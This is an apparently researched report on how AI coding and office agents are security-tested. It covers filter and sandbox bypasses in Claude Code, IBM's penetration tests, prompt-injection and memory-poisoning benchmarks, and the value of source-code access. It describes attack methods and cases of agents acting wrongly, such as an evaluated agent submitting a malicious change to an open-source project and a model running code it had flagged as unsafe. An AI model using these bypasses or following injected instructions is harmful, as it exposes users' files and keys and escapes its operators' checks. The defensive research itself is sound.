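Adversa sells agent security testing, so it benefits from alarming results. Neither *GuardFall* nor the coverage in SecurityWeek and SC Media includes replies from the agents' maintainers. Replies would help show whether the maintainers meant their filters to protect against attackers. For example, SWE-agent's list of blocked programs is there to keep the agent from getting stuck in interactive software, and Adversa accepts that it is not a security measure. Adversa did publish its test cases, so maintainers can check the results.

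### Repairs

The most direct repair for a check that stops analysing when a command is too complex is to make it fail closed. Adversa proposed blocking any such command, which would mean changing one line in Claude Code but would also block long, harmless chains. It preferred a repair in which the program would compare every part of a chain with the deny rules, which is quick, and apply the limit only to the slower analysis that follows. The interface would stay responsive, and the deny rules would apply to chains of any length.

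According to Ishikawa, Anthropic has since made Claude Code's Bash checks fail closed for certain commands that the shell and the analyser interpret differently. This change came in version 2.1.214 in July, which also stopped commands longer than 10,000 characters from ever running automatically. In both cases the user is still prompted and can approve the command, so the protection depends on their decision. Claude Code can also be prevented from starting if its sandbox is unavailable or if it can't fetch an organisation's current rules, but an administrator or user has to turn these settings on.

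A check should also examine what will actually run or be opened. For symbolic links, Claude Code now applies an allow rule only if both the requested path and the file it leads to match, and a deny rule if either matches. When a tool opens the approved file, Claude Code confirms that the path still leads to the same place, because someone could change a link after the check.

For shell commands, Continue's approach is the closest equivalent in the survey, and Adversa estimates that an experienced engineer could reproduce it in two days. Using it is more of a burden than building it, because Continue prompts for approval of many harmless commands. Developers who tire of the prompts may switch on automatic approval, which removes most of the benefit.

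Even a careful filter can judge only the command, not everything the resulting program will do. According to Anthropic's documentation, a deny rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program", since the same program can start in ways the rule doesn't match. The documentation recommends a sandbox for firmer limits, because it restricts file and network access regardless of the command's text. In Adversa's test of SWE-agent, a destructive command ran inside the container and left the marker file on the host untouched.

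Sandboxes can have flaws too. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* describes one in Claude Code's network filter, which interpreted some host names differently from the code that made the connection. An attacker could use this difference to reach a server the user had not allowed. The flaw existed from October 2025 until version 2.1.88.

A sandbox also can't protect what the agent needs inside it. A developer who gives an agent a real project often leaves passwords and access keys within its reach. Adversa recommends starting the agent with a separate home folder that contains no keys, so an attacker who gets past both the filter and the sandbox has less to steal.

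## How much does code access add to testing from outside?

The Claude Code leak showed what one team found with the source code, but not how much the code helped, because the team might have found some of the same things without it. Measuring how much it helps requires comparing tests done with and without the code, and the result depends partly on what is counted.

### What "more" could mean

Testers with access to the code might find a larger number of distinct flaws, find more severe ones, or find the same flaws sooner than testers without it. They might also raise fewer false alarms or explain better what went wrong. A team can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), which compares testing techniques on a Java application, includes a scorecard with separate columns for confirmed flaws, hours spent, flaws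 found per hour, how exploitable the flaws are, and their types.

The number of flaws a tool finds depends on whether findings with the same root cause are counted separately. In *Comparing AI Application Security Testing Platforms*, Carettoni and Trummer checked by hand the findings of two commercial AI testing tools on two open-source web applications. On one application, seven of one tool's 24 confirmed findings had the same root cause, so counting that cause once reduces the total to 18.

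Access to the code can also lead to more false alarms, as ClawAudit's low precision on OpenClaw showed. AI models that read code can raise false alarms too. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes a month in which 11 security experts used Anthropic's model on source code and other material. The model reported many problems, but only a fraction proved to be true exposures when the experts checked whether an attacker could reach them and whether existing controls already stopped them.

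Code access can help testers explain the cause of a flaw, which is valuable even if they find no more flaws than they would from outside. An outside tester can report that the agent opened a forbidden file, while a tester with the code can point to the comparison that allowed it. Developers who know the cause are more likely to close every route to the file, not just the one reported.

### A fair comparison

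A fair test would use one version of one agent, with the same model, settings and user accounts for everyone. The organisers would recruit testers of similar skill and decide at random who gets the code. Each team would have the same money and time, including time spent reading the code. The team with the code would also need to run the agent, since otherwise the test would compare reading with running. Nobody could test both with and without the code, because a tester who had read it would still remember it when testing from outside.

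Judges would then decide which reports are real, merge those with the same root cause and rate their severity. They shouldn't know which team wrote each report, so someone would first have to remove file names and line numbers, which would reveal the team.

Each side also needs several teams, because two teams with identical access will find different flaws. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, reports that different AI models find different shares of the bugs in the same target. Repeating the test with the same team also helps, and NetSPI's *Evaluating Autonomous Pentesting Tools* makes repeatability one of the four components of its score.

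Stories from practice rarely meet these conditions. SANS's training course *SEC536* describes testers who found five critical flaws on the first day in a system that a skilled person had tested a year earlier. The later testers had the source code, but they also had an AI agent, and the system may have changed in the meantime, so it is unknown how much the code helped.

### Why a ratio of totals is not enough

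In an invented example, two teams test the same agent for a week. The team with the code finds 12 distinct flaws and the team without it finds eight, a ratio of 1.5. Very different results could give the same ratio.

| Found by both teams | Found only with the code | Found only from outside | All flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 15 |
| 0 | 12 | 8 | 20 |

In the top row, the outside team added nothing. In the bottom row, dropping either team would lose everything it found. In the middle row, an owner who had already paid for the outside test would learn of seven more flaws by adding the code-based test, and one who had paid for the code-based test would learn of three more by adding the outside test. Those three may be more valuable than the seven if one of them lets a stranger take over the machine.

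Outside testers might still be able to find some of the seven flaws that the first outside team missed. If a second outside team tested the agent and found four of them, only three would remain that no outsider had found, and a third team might reduce that number again. With only one outside team, the ordinary difference between any two groups of testers would look like an effect of code access.

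### IBM's two penetration tests

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research carried out two on proprietary agents, whose source code outsiders can rarely study.

The first agent was an assistant for GitHub, a site where developers store code and discuss bug reports. When a developer added a special tag to a bug report, the assistant searched the project for the cause and proposed a repair. The testers had the application code, a diagram of the infrastructure and an isolated copy of the service. They write that this access "was not required for the penetration test, but accelerated the analysis", and that a determined attacker could have inferred similar information from outside.

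The testers found that one attack needed only black-box access. Someone without permission to change a project could file a false bug report and get the assistant to recommend a harmful change. The assistant often believed the report even when it contradicted the project's actual code. The assistant posted detailed replies even when an attack failed, and anyone could practise on a project of their own before trying a more valuable target.

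A second attack let the testers run their own code on the machine hosting the assistant. The assistant could run shell commands only if they were on an allowlist, which the developers had based on the commands agents often used in benchmark tests. A denylist was supposed to catch dangerous commands, but the program compared commands with fixed text patterns and skipped the denylist once a command matched the allowlist. Some allowed commands also had lesser-known features that could start other programs.

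The order of the two checks is easy to see in the code. An outsider would have to infer it from which commands ran, and the model might reword or refuse some of the attempts. Access to the code probably shortened this kind of work, although the paper doesn't report which findings came from reading it.

The second test covered a platform on which users build their own agents. Eykholt and colleagues don't say whether they had the platform's code. The platform let agents run Python, and its designers had left most safeguards to the users. In one trial, the model identified a piece of code as possibly unsafe and ran it anyway. A debugging screen also let users run code without the model.

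Once inside the container, the testers found that it barely isolated the code it ran. It allowed connections to any outside address, blocked few requests to the operating system and had access to sensitive resources on the host. It also contained certificates and the addresses of internal services. Files stayed in storage between sessions, so one user might have been able to read another's. The testers observed all this from inside the running system, so anyone who got that far without the source code could have seen it too.

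These tests are good evidence that skilled people can break into an agent without its code, but weaker evidence about how much the code adds. The paper doesn't report how many hours the testers spent, so the size of the speed-up is unknown. The testers also had the code from the start of the first test, so their view that they could have managed without it is a judgement, though an experienced one. We don't know whether they would have found all the same flaws.

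### The nearest controlled experiments

No published study appears to have compared matched teams testing the same language model agent with and without access to its scaffolding code. The closest experiments on agents vary some other kind of information.

*VeriGrey*, which records the agent's tool calls, beat a black-box method by 33 points with GPT-4.1 when both had 100 runs per task. But it also writes attacks that fit the user's task, which doesn't require the record. Removing only the record reduced its lead by 11 points, so the full gap overstates the value of inside information about threefold.

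AgentFuzz's test with generic opening requests has the opposite problem, because it still used the code in other ways. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacks become stronger when the attacker can see the model's reasoning, but that reasoning isn't source code. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, found that standard attacks on three combinations of defences succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, while attacks tailored to the known defences succeeded 8% to 11% of the time. This difference reflects both the attackers' knowledge and the extra effort they put in.

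The best-controlled comparison, *Towards Optimal Agentic Architectures for Offensive Security Tasks* (David and Gervais, 2026), uses AI agents as the testers, not as the software under test. David and Gervais built 20 small programs, each with one deliberate flaw that an attacker could reach over the network. Three AI models, each in five arrangements of one or more agents, attacked every program both with and without its source code, for 300 runs each way. The testers with the code could still attack the running program, and the tools and budget were the same in both cases.

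With the code, 67.0% of runs found and demonstrated the flaw, compared with 32.7% without it. The code raised the success rate on 14 of the 20 programs and lowered it on none. The benefit varied greatly with the type of flaw.

| Flaw | Demonstrated with code | Demonstrated without code |
|---|---|---|
| Database injection through a login form | 100% | 100% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 100% | 100% |
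| Command injection | 100% | 67% |
| Forged login token accepted | 100% | 40% |
| Missing check on who may see a record | 53% | 20% |
| Privileged password written into the program | 73% | 0% |
| User can choose where the program writes a file | 67% | 0% |
| Use of memory the program has already released | 0% | 0% |

For the last flaw in the table, every run with the code named the right type of flaw, but none could demonstrate it. In total, 49 runs across four of the programs named the right type without demonstrating the flaw. If naming the type counts as a success, the success rate with the code rises from 67.0% to 83.3%, while the rate without it stays at 32.7%.

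Access to the code doubled the chance that a single attempt would succeed, but the advantage looks smaller when measured by the number of distinct flaws found across all runs. Each program had 15 runs with the code and 15 without. At least one run with the code demonstrated the flaw in 16 of the 20 programs. At least one run without it did so in 13 programs, all among those 16, so the code added only three flaws to the combined list.

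These results may not carry over to real agents. The programs had between 15 and 44 lines, so a model could read all of the code at once and had few lines to search for the flaw. An agent's scaffolding can have hundreds of thousands of lines, which makes the code slower to read but also leaves an outside tester more to guess. None of the programs contained a language model that might refuse a request or change a value before it reaches a tool.

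Studies of ordinary web software also found more flaws with access to the code than by testing from outside. Finifter and Wagner, in *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, examined nine versions of the same application. A person reviewing the code found more than an automated black-box tool, but the two methods were complementary. Because this compared a human expert with a program, the expert's skill may explain part of the result. *Static analysis versus penetration testing* (2013) describes an experiment in which nine people tested two blogging applications. Static analysis found more flaws than black-box testing, and in less time.

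### What vendors report

Companies that sell AI-run penetration tests claim much larger gains from code access. Brown's *Why code access drives higher ROI in AI Pentesting* draws on more than 1,000 tests by the security company Aikido. Tests with code access reportedly found seven times as many high-severity and critical flaws as what Aikido calls grey-box tests, and needed 15 agent launches per finding instead of 31. The tests covered software in general, and Brown doesn't mention language model agents as targets.

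Brown doesn't say whether the two groups of tests covered similar applications. Customers who share their code may have larger programs, or may have bought longer tests. Brown also gives no raw counts and doesn't specify whether "seven times" refers to totals or to the average per test. If it refers to totals and, for example, 875 of 1,000 tests included code access, the ratio would be seven to one even if access made no difference.

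The severity ratings may also be unreliable. Carettoni and Trummer checked 49 genuine findings from Aikido's tool and changed 15 of the ratings, lowering 14. If the tool overrates severity more often when it has the code, the sevenfold figure would be too high. Brown works in product marketing at Aikido, which benefits if customers share their code. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how much code access adds, although access may well add something.

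Escape, a rival vendor, ran a more useful experiment. It used its own tool, Cascade, to test the same applications with and without the code. *Modern AI-powered Pentesting Tools In-Depth benchmark* gives these results.

| Application | All findings, without code | All findings, with code | High-severity, without code | High-severity, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck Store | 19 | 20 | 14 | 15 |
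| Fider | 26 | 28 | 4 | 4 |
| Photoview | 12 | 28 | 7 | 7 |

The total rose from 57 findings to 76, but 16 of the 19 extra findings came from Photoview. High-severity findings rose only from 25 to 26. Escape also tested Juice Shop, a practice application with deliberate flaws, but left those results out of its conclusions because the model may have memorised published solutions.

On Fider and Photoview, Cascade found as many high-severity flaws without the code as with it. Escape concludes that Cascade missed none by working without the code, but equal totals can't establish this. Four flaws found with the code and four found without it could be eight different flaws, and Escape doesn't publish a list that would show whether they were the same.

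Escape's method may also understate what the code reveals. Escape says Cascade reports a flaw only after demonstrating it on the running application, so the count would omit any real flaw that the tool found in the code but couldn't trigger.

The benchmark also suggests that the tester can matter more than access to the code. Claude Opus 4.8, working without Escape's surrounding software, found seven flaws in Fider whether or not it had the code. Cascade found 26 without the code. Escape has an interest in this result because it sells the surrounding software, and it also ran the tests and judged the findings itself.

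A third comparison can't measure the value of code access, because both tools had the source code. Carettoni and Trummer, who work for the security firm Doyensec, describe uploading it to XBOW as well as to the tool made by its competitor Aikido, which sponsored the study. Aikido's tool produced 49 genuine findings and XBOW produced 31. Aikido nevertheless attributes the difference to source code and writes that XBOW tests from the outside, with "no code context".

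The study still provides useful data on overlap. Of the about 73 flaws the two tools found, only seven were identical findings, three on Fider and four on Photoview. The authors suspect that a closer look at root causes would reveal more matches. The tools also differed in other ways. XBOW, for example, could log in with only one account. Even so, both tools had the code and produced very different lists, so a low overlap between a team with the code and a team without it would not show that access caused the difference.

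### Rare branches and persistent outsiders

People who favour code access argue that some flaws depend on conditions that an outsider has no reason to try. The 50-command limit in Claude Code is an example, because nothing in ordinary use suggests that the 51st command matters. The built-in password in David and Gervais's experiment is another. None of the 15 runs without the code found it, while most runs with the code did. Code also helps testers notice when one function lacks a check that similar functions have, as with Paperclip's import function.

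The opposing argument is that attackers rarely have a deadline, so a flaw that is hard to find in one attempt may be easy to find in many. For example, 40% of runs without the code demonstrated the forged login token. If further attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the chance of at least one success in five would be 92% (1 − 0.6^5). David and Gervais also found that running three agents independently instead of one raised the success rate by 20.0 percentage points without the code, but by only 6.7 points with it.

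Outsiders can also sometimes reconstruct hidden material. In *Just Ask* (2026), researchers recovered some of Claude Code's internal instructions by questioning it, and these closely matched the instructions in the decompiled program. However, *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (2026) reports that such reconstruction gets worse as the instructions become longer and more structured.

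Questioning the agent also can't recover the permission checks or the parser, which the prompt usually leaves out. An outsider has to infer these from the agent's behavior, which works only if different rules produce visibly different results. The order of IBM's two command checks could be inferred this way, but a password that must be typed exactly has almost no visible effect until someone enters it.

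Code access therefore adds most for flaws that depend on a rare condition, a secret value or an undocumented entry point. It adds little when ordinary hostile input produces a visible error, as with the database injection in David and Gervais's experiment. Testing from outside has an advantage when the flaw lies in the model's behaviour. For example, reading the scaffolding would not have shown how often the IBM assistant would accept a false bug report that the project's code contradicted.

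## What does reading the code fail to show?

Source code shows which actions an agent can take, but not how often its model will choose them when an attacker interferes. Suppose the online shop's developers have fixed `look_up_orders`, and the support agent can also send email. Someone reading the code can see that nothing stops the agent from emailing one customer's order to a stranger. But whether it will do so after reading a complaint with hidden instructions depends on the model, and the code contains only the model's name.

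### The same code with different models

In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran OpenClaw with five models and changed nothing else. In each of 120 test cases, the agent encountered hostile text in an instruction file, an email or a web page while doing ordinary office work. The attack succeeded in 40% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 75% with GPT-5.1. The gap was wider for some of the most harmful actions. Sonnet never forwarded credentials or carried out a destructive action, while GPT-5.1 did so in 60% to 63% of the cases that tested for it. Reading OpenClaw's code would not reveal these differences, because the code permits these actions with any model.

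A newer or more capable model isn't always safer. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* (2026) compares four models that receive their prompts from identical code. Attackers diverted GPT-3.5 Turbo from its task in 97% of trials and the much newer GPT-4.1 mini in 96%, but they never diverted Claude Haiku 4.5. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) keeps the scaffolding fixed and reports that more capable models were more susceptible to the attack, perhaps because they follow instructions more reliably, including an attacker's.

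For some flaws, the choice of model hardly matters. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (2026) examines hooks, which are commands that the scaffolding runs automatically at certain moments, such as before a tool call. An attacker who controls an update to a third-party hook can change what it does. In Codex CLI, OpenClaw and Claude Code, the attack's success rate hardly varied between models (a standard deviation of at most 2.5 percentage points), because the scaffolding runs the hook without involving the model. A reader can find this flaw in the code, and replacing the model would not fix it.

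### Three tests of behaviour under attack

Behavioural tests measure how often an attack works on a running agent. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tests how agents handle untrusted replies from outside services such as Gmail and Salesforce. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (Zhu and Yang, 2026) presents TrajRed, which also scores how far an attack redirects an agent. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models. None of these methods depends on the scaffolding's source code.

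| Test | What the attacker controls and sees | Targets | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentRedBench | Controls replies from outside services; sees tool definitions and a judge's feedback on up to five attempts | Eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | 32% to 81%, depending on the model |
| TrajRed | Controls one piece of outside content; learns from records of the agent's tool calls on practice tasks | Small open models doing simulated office tasks | 41.8%, against 34.9% for the best existing method |
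| GPT-Red | Controls one tool reply or a few unprotected files; has a limited number of queries and sometimes sees the full record of a run | OpenAI models | 84% of scenarios with GPT-5.1; under 4% of attempts with GPT-5.6 |

In AgentRedBench, every model works with the same simulated services. Attacks succeeded 32.1% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most resistant model, and 79.5% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, from the same company. These rates overstate how often attacks succeed in general, because Dingeto and Leeney started with 1,731 candidate scenarios and kept only those in which an attack had at least partly succeeded against Haiku. They therefore treat the rates as upper bounds and rely on the ranking of the models.

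But the selection also affects the ranking. Haiku had already failed every scenario that Dingeto and Leeney kept, so its rate is probably more inflated than the others, and part of its 47-point gap with Sonnet may come from the selection. Sonnet's lead over the six OpenAI and Google models, whose rates ranged from 63.7% to 81.4%, is better evidence.

The scaffolding's code also can't show how carefully users will phrase their requests, and that wording affected how often attacks succeeded. In two of the benchmark's five types of attack, the user's request explicitly limited what the agent could change, and these attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time with any model.

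TrajRed compares the agent's tool calls with the sequence the attacker wants. One simple attack never succeeded, but in a simulated Slack workspace it got the agent an average of 24% of the way through that sequence. A test that recorded only success or failure would have missed this. TrajRed's overall lead is smaller than it looks, because the average weights four simulated workplaces equally, even though two of them have only 14 and 16 test cases. If every case counted equally, TrajRed's success rate would be about 29% and the best existing method's about 25%.

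Zhu and Yang also show that a low attack success rate can reflect a model's lack of ability. They attacked Qwen models of several sizes in the same environment. Attacks on the smallest model succeeded 0.1% of the time, but it completed only 10.2% of its ordinary tasks, so it may have been unable to carry out the attacker's instructions. Attacks on the mid-sized model used in the main test succeeded 41.8% of the time, and it completed 30.8% of its tasks. For a larger model, the figures were 18.7% and 27.7%, which is better evidence of resistance. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret unless testers also report how many ordinary tasks the agent completes.

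The strongest headline result is from OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which reports that the system broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios from a public competition, compared with 13% for human testers. Wallace and colleagues caution that this doesn't make GPT-Red better than people overall, because people may think of new kinds of attack. GPT-Red's success rate fell below 4% against GPT-5.6.

But OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so the low figure partly measures how well the model learned to resist one attacker. On harder attacks and unfamiliar tasks that OpenAI kept out of the training, GPT-5.6's average defense rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. The competition test, however, omitted the protections that a finished product adds around the model, so it probably overstates what a real attacker would achieve. Estimating by how much would require examining those protections.

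GPT-Red also attacked an agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on, but incomplete information about the agent's model and scaffolding. It got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Setting prices and ordering stock were part of the agent's job, so those functions would not have looked like flaws in the code. A careful reader might still have asked how the agent checked who was giving it instructions.

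### Twelve agents built for security testing

In *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team*, Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues (2026) attacked 12 open-source agents that test the security of other systems, using seven models in total. Such agents run powerful tools and read data from systems they don't control. The researchers assumed the attacker controls only the system under test and knows nothing about the agent or its operator.

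In all 12 agents, the attacker could run code in the environment where the agent executes commands. In 10 of them, the attacker could also at least partly compromise the operator's host computer. The paper's text reports full remote code execution on the host in eight cases, but its summary table lists nine. Three agents had no sandbox, so any code run in the agent's environment ran on the host.

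In the largest experiment, the researchers ran 10 agents with six models in three scenarios, and the attack succeeded in 176 of 180 runs (97.8%). The other four runs failed because the model declined to begin the security test, not because it recognised the attack. Choosing a different model would have made almost no difference, unlike in Wei and colleagues' tests. The researchers had rebuilt the agents' prompts and main tools in a shared framework, so the 97.8% describes how models behave with those prompts and tools, not how the complete agents behave.

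One of two recurring design flaws was weak separation between the orchestrator, which manages the agent and holds its access keys, and the worker, which runs its commands. In some agents, the worker could change files that the orchestrator later ran or trusted. In others, it could reach the orchestrator's controls over the network without logging in.

The second was excess privilege. Some network tools need special rights, but developers often gave the whole worker more rights than its tools required, sometimes for convenience. These extra rights weakened the barrier between the container and the host.

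A reviewer could have found both flaws by reading the code and configuration, but would not have learned that six different models would let the attacker in almost every time.

### Designing for an untrusted model

Pasquini and colleagues argue that developers can't count on any model to resist manipulation. They advise designing the scaffolding as if the model might do anything, including act maliciously, and limiting the damage it could cause. Developers who follow this advice assume that the attacker controls the model, in addition to knowing the code, which is all that Kerckhoffs's principle has them assume. The worker should hold no secrets and have as few privileges as possible. Tools that need special rights should run separately and accept only a narrow set of requests. Software outside the worker should enforce the network rules, and only the user should be able to change them.

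When the scaffolding's design rules out a harm, developers no longer need to know how often an attacker could get the model to attempt it. The same restrictions also limit the damage from mistakes the model makes when nobody is attacking it. In the shop, the scaffolding could allow emails only to the address on the customer's account. The agent then could not email an order to a stranger, whichever model it used.

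This approach can't rule out harm that looks like the agent's normal work. The support agent has to write to customers, and no simple rule can check whether its messages are true. In some AgentRedBench attacks, the message goes to the right person but the attacker has changed its content. Developers still need behavioural tests to estimate these risks.

Pasquini and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker could still misuse the worker within its network limits, and that agents save memories too often for a person to approve each one. They propose their design without testing an agent built that way. The researchers work at Cracken, which sells its own security-testing platform, so they have an interest in showing that rival tools are unsafe.

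### What lies outside the repository

Some of an agent's behaviour depends on material that a company keeps on its own servers, such as the system message for Codex CLI. Anthropic reports that the system prompt on claude.ai, its chat website, improved how Claude Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests. A company can change a hosted prompt without changing anything on the user's machine, and a reviewer who has only the repository would not notice.

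The code also doesn't show which settings each user chooses, only the defaults. Pasquini and colleagues turned on every optional sandbox and guardrail and assumed users had replaced the default passwords. An agent whose user had done neither would be easier to attack, even though its code would be the same.

How an agent uses its model can matter even more. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, all 200 prompt injection attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning and no extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

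Testers can overestimate the effect of repeated attacks if they extrapolate from the success rate of a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts (1 − 0.822^20). The actual rate was well below that even after 200 attempts, so some targets or attacks must have been much harder than others.

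A model update can change the risk while the code stays the same. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's figures for one prompt injection test show that after 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. This update helped, but the results for GPT-4.1 mini suggest that newer models aren't always better. A company relying on last year's test may therefore have results for a model it no longer uses.

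### Memories and approvals

An agent with memory can carry an attack into a later session. In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an agent reads a note and stores a malicious instruction from it. Someone then removes the note. When the user asks for an expense summary in a new session, the agent writes one but names the wrong recipient. A test that checked only for a finished summary would miss the problem.

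*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store false memories, which could influence later conversations. How long the danger lasts depends on the memory system. *MemoryDojo* (2026) followed planted memories for up to 60 sessions. Most systems retrieved them less often over time, but Letta still retrieved them more than half the time, probably because it supplies certain memories in every session.

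Someone reading the code could notice this feature of Letta, but could not know which memories a particular installation has stored. Behavioural tests can miss delayed effects too, as AgentFuzz did with a flaw that needed a second exchange. A tester has to check what the agent does in later sessions.

Code also shows when an agent will ask for approval, but not whether the user will understand the question. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information, often because it displayed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. Some reports fall into both groups. People who had no problem would not have filed a report, so these figures don't show how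 often approval works.

Users who turn on automatic approval may still be supervising the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users approved actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have been watching the work as a whole instead of judging each command. Because users can turn on automatic approval, a reviewer who finds an approval prompt in the code shouldn't assume that it will stop a harmful action.

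### What each method can establish

Code review can support a claim about every possible input. If the shop's email tool accepts only the address on the customer's account, and no other tool can send data out, no wording of an attack can make the agent send an order to any other address. This holds as long as the reviewer has read the code correctly, the installed version matches it and nobody has turned the check off. Behavioural testing can't prove such a claim, because an attack that nobody has tested might still work.

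A behavioural test can prove that an attack works, sometimes without access to the code, as IBM's testers found with false bug reports. It can also estimate how often the attack works, but seeing no successes doesn't prove that the rate is zero. The Decoder reports that no attack on a browser agent using Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of all attacks, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 2.3%. Real attackers don't choose attacks at random, and they can repeat whatever works.

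A behavioural test result also applies only to the combination of model and scaffolding tested. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) reports tests of the same model on identical files in Claude Code and in Copilot CLI, GitHub's coding agent. Claude Code was safer against some attacks and Copilot CLI against others, because each had a different safeguard. Wei and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in three agent frameworks and measured attack rates from 40.0% to 48.6%, although chance may explain some of the difference.

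*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) also found evidence, though only suggestive (p = 0.07), that the effect of scaffolding differs between models. It tested compliance with banking rules, without attackers. One model followed the rules in 93.6% of cases when a second model reviewed its work, but in only 82.1% when it had to search for the relevant policy. Other models changed less. This is a reason not to test a model in one agent and assume the result holds in another.

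An agent can pass a code review or a behavioural test and still be unsafe. If the code permits a destructive action that the current model never takes, the next model update may change that behaviour. Even when the code blocks every forbidden action, an attacker can misuse the remaining actions if the model is easy to mislead. Developers can use the code to decide which actions to block outright and which to leave to the model's judgement, then test the model on the second group. They need to repeat those tests whenever the model, prompt or settings change, even if the code stays the same.

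## Who should be able to see the code, and how should findings be disclosed?

Developers can always review their own agent's code, but outsiders need permission unless the code is public. An owner can publish the code, show it privately to hired testers, give government evaluators access, or keep it secret.

| Arrangement | Who can look for flaws in the code | Who can check a repair | Who could misuse the information |
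|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source release | Anyone | Anyone | Any attacker, including one who reads a fix before users install it |
| Private access for contracted testers | The owner and the testers | The owner, and the testers if their access continues | A dishonest tester, or someone who steals the tester's files |
| Access for government evaluators | The owner and the evaluators | Both, while access lasts | An insider at either organisation, or an intruder |
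| Secrecy | The owner's staff | The owner's staff | An insider, or anyone after a leak |

An owner can combine these arrangements, and outsiders can still test the running product under any of them. IBM's penetration tests show what private access can add to public knowledge. Eykholt and colleagues point out that earlier research had mostly covered open-source agents, so it was unclear whether proprietary ones were any safer. But when testing is private, users usually have to trust the owner to fix the vulnerabilities.

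### What laboratories have shared with governments

In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described their work with two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's team understand the system's architecture. CAISI later found two flaws that could have let an attacker control the computers the agent could access in a session and impersonate the user on other websites.

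The team at first thought the product's defences made these flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined the flaws with an attack on the model's behaviour, which worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the protections, internal policies, the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and models with some guardrails removed. OpenAI also switched off some protections so that AISI could test others separately. AISI wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, changes to enforcement and further training of its filters.

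Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access. Anthropic shared the architecture of its safeguards, known vulnerabilities and the scores its filters gave to test messages, which it says helped testers "target high-value testing areas rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". One finding led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw. AISI also says that non-public tools and safeguard details helped its evaluations, in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

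None of these statements mentions access to scaffolding source code or compares the results with those of testers who lacked the extra information. The companies also benefit from appearing cooperative. OpenAI acknowledges that real attackers would not have had the same access and would have had a much harder time finding some of the failures. The statements are therefore evidence that inside information helps testers, but they don't show how much.

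Privileged testing has its own risks. The AI Security Institute, which can disable a model's usual filters for testing, reported that in July 2026 an agent under evaluation submitted a malicious change to a real open-source project.

### Does public code bring repairs or attacks?

In May 2026, NHS England began making most of its public code repositories private. OECD's *NHS England Restricts Open-Source Code Access Over AI Vulnerability Fears* (2026) attributes this to concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could find and exploit flaws in the code. Later that month, the UK government published guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, telling departments to keep code open by default.

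According to the guidance, publishing code doesn't create weaknesses and gives attackers only a modest advantage, because they can also probe the running service, although AI may increase this advantage. A department that wants to keep code closed should explain who the likely attacker is, what they would gain from publication and how that could cause harm.

*Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026) supports the guidance and adds that independent researchers had already archived the NHS code. The Claude Code leak also showed how hard it is to recall published code. VentureBeat reports that GitHub briefly removed more than 8,000 copies and adaptations in response to copyright notices, but rewritten versions kept spreading.

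Kimmich and John also argue that a decision to close code because of one restricted model will soon be out of date, since freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by only four or five months. This shows that restricting models gives only short-lived protection, but it could also be a reason to close code, because more people will be able to find the flaws in public code if every attacker soon has a capable model.

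The word "modestly" in the guidance is a judgement, because the guidance doesn't measure attacks on comparable open and closed systems. In David and Gervais's experiment, repeated runs without the code demonstrated most of the flaws that runs with the code did, which suggests that secrecy delays a persistent attacker more often than it stops one.

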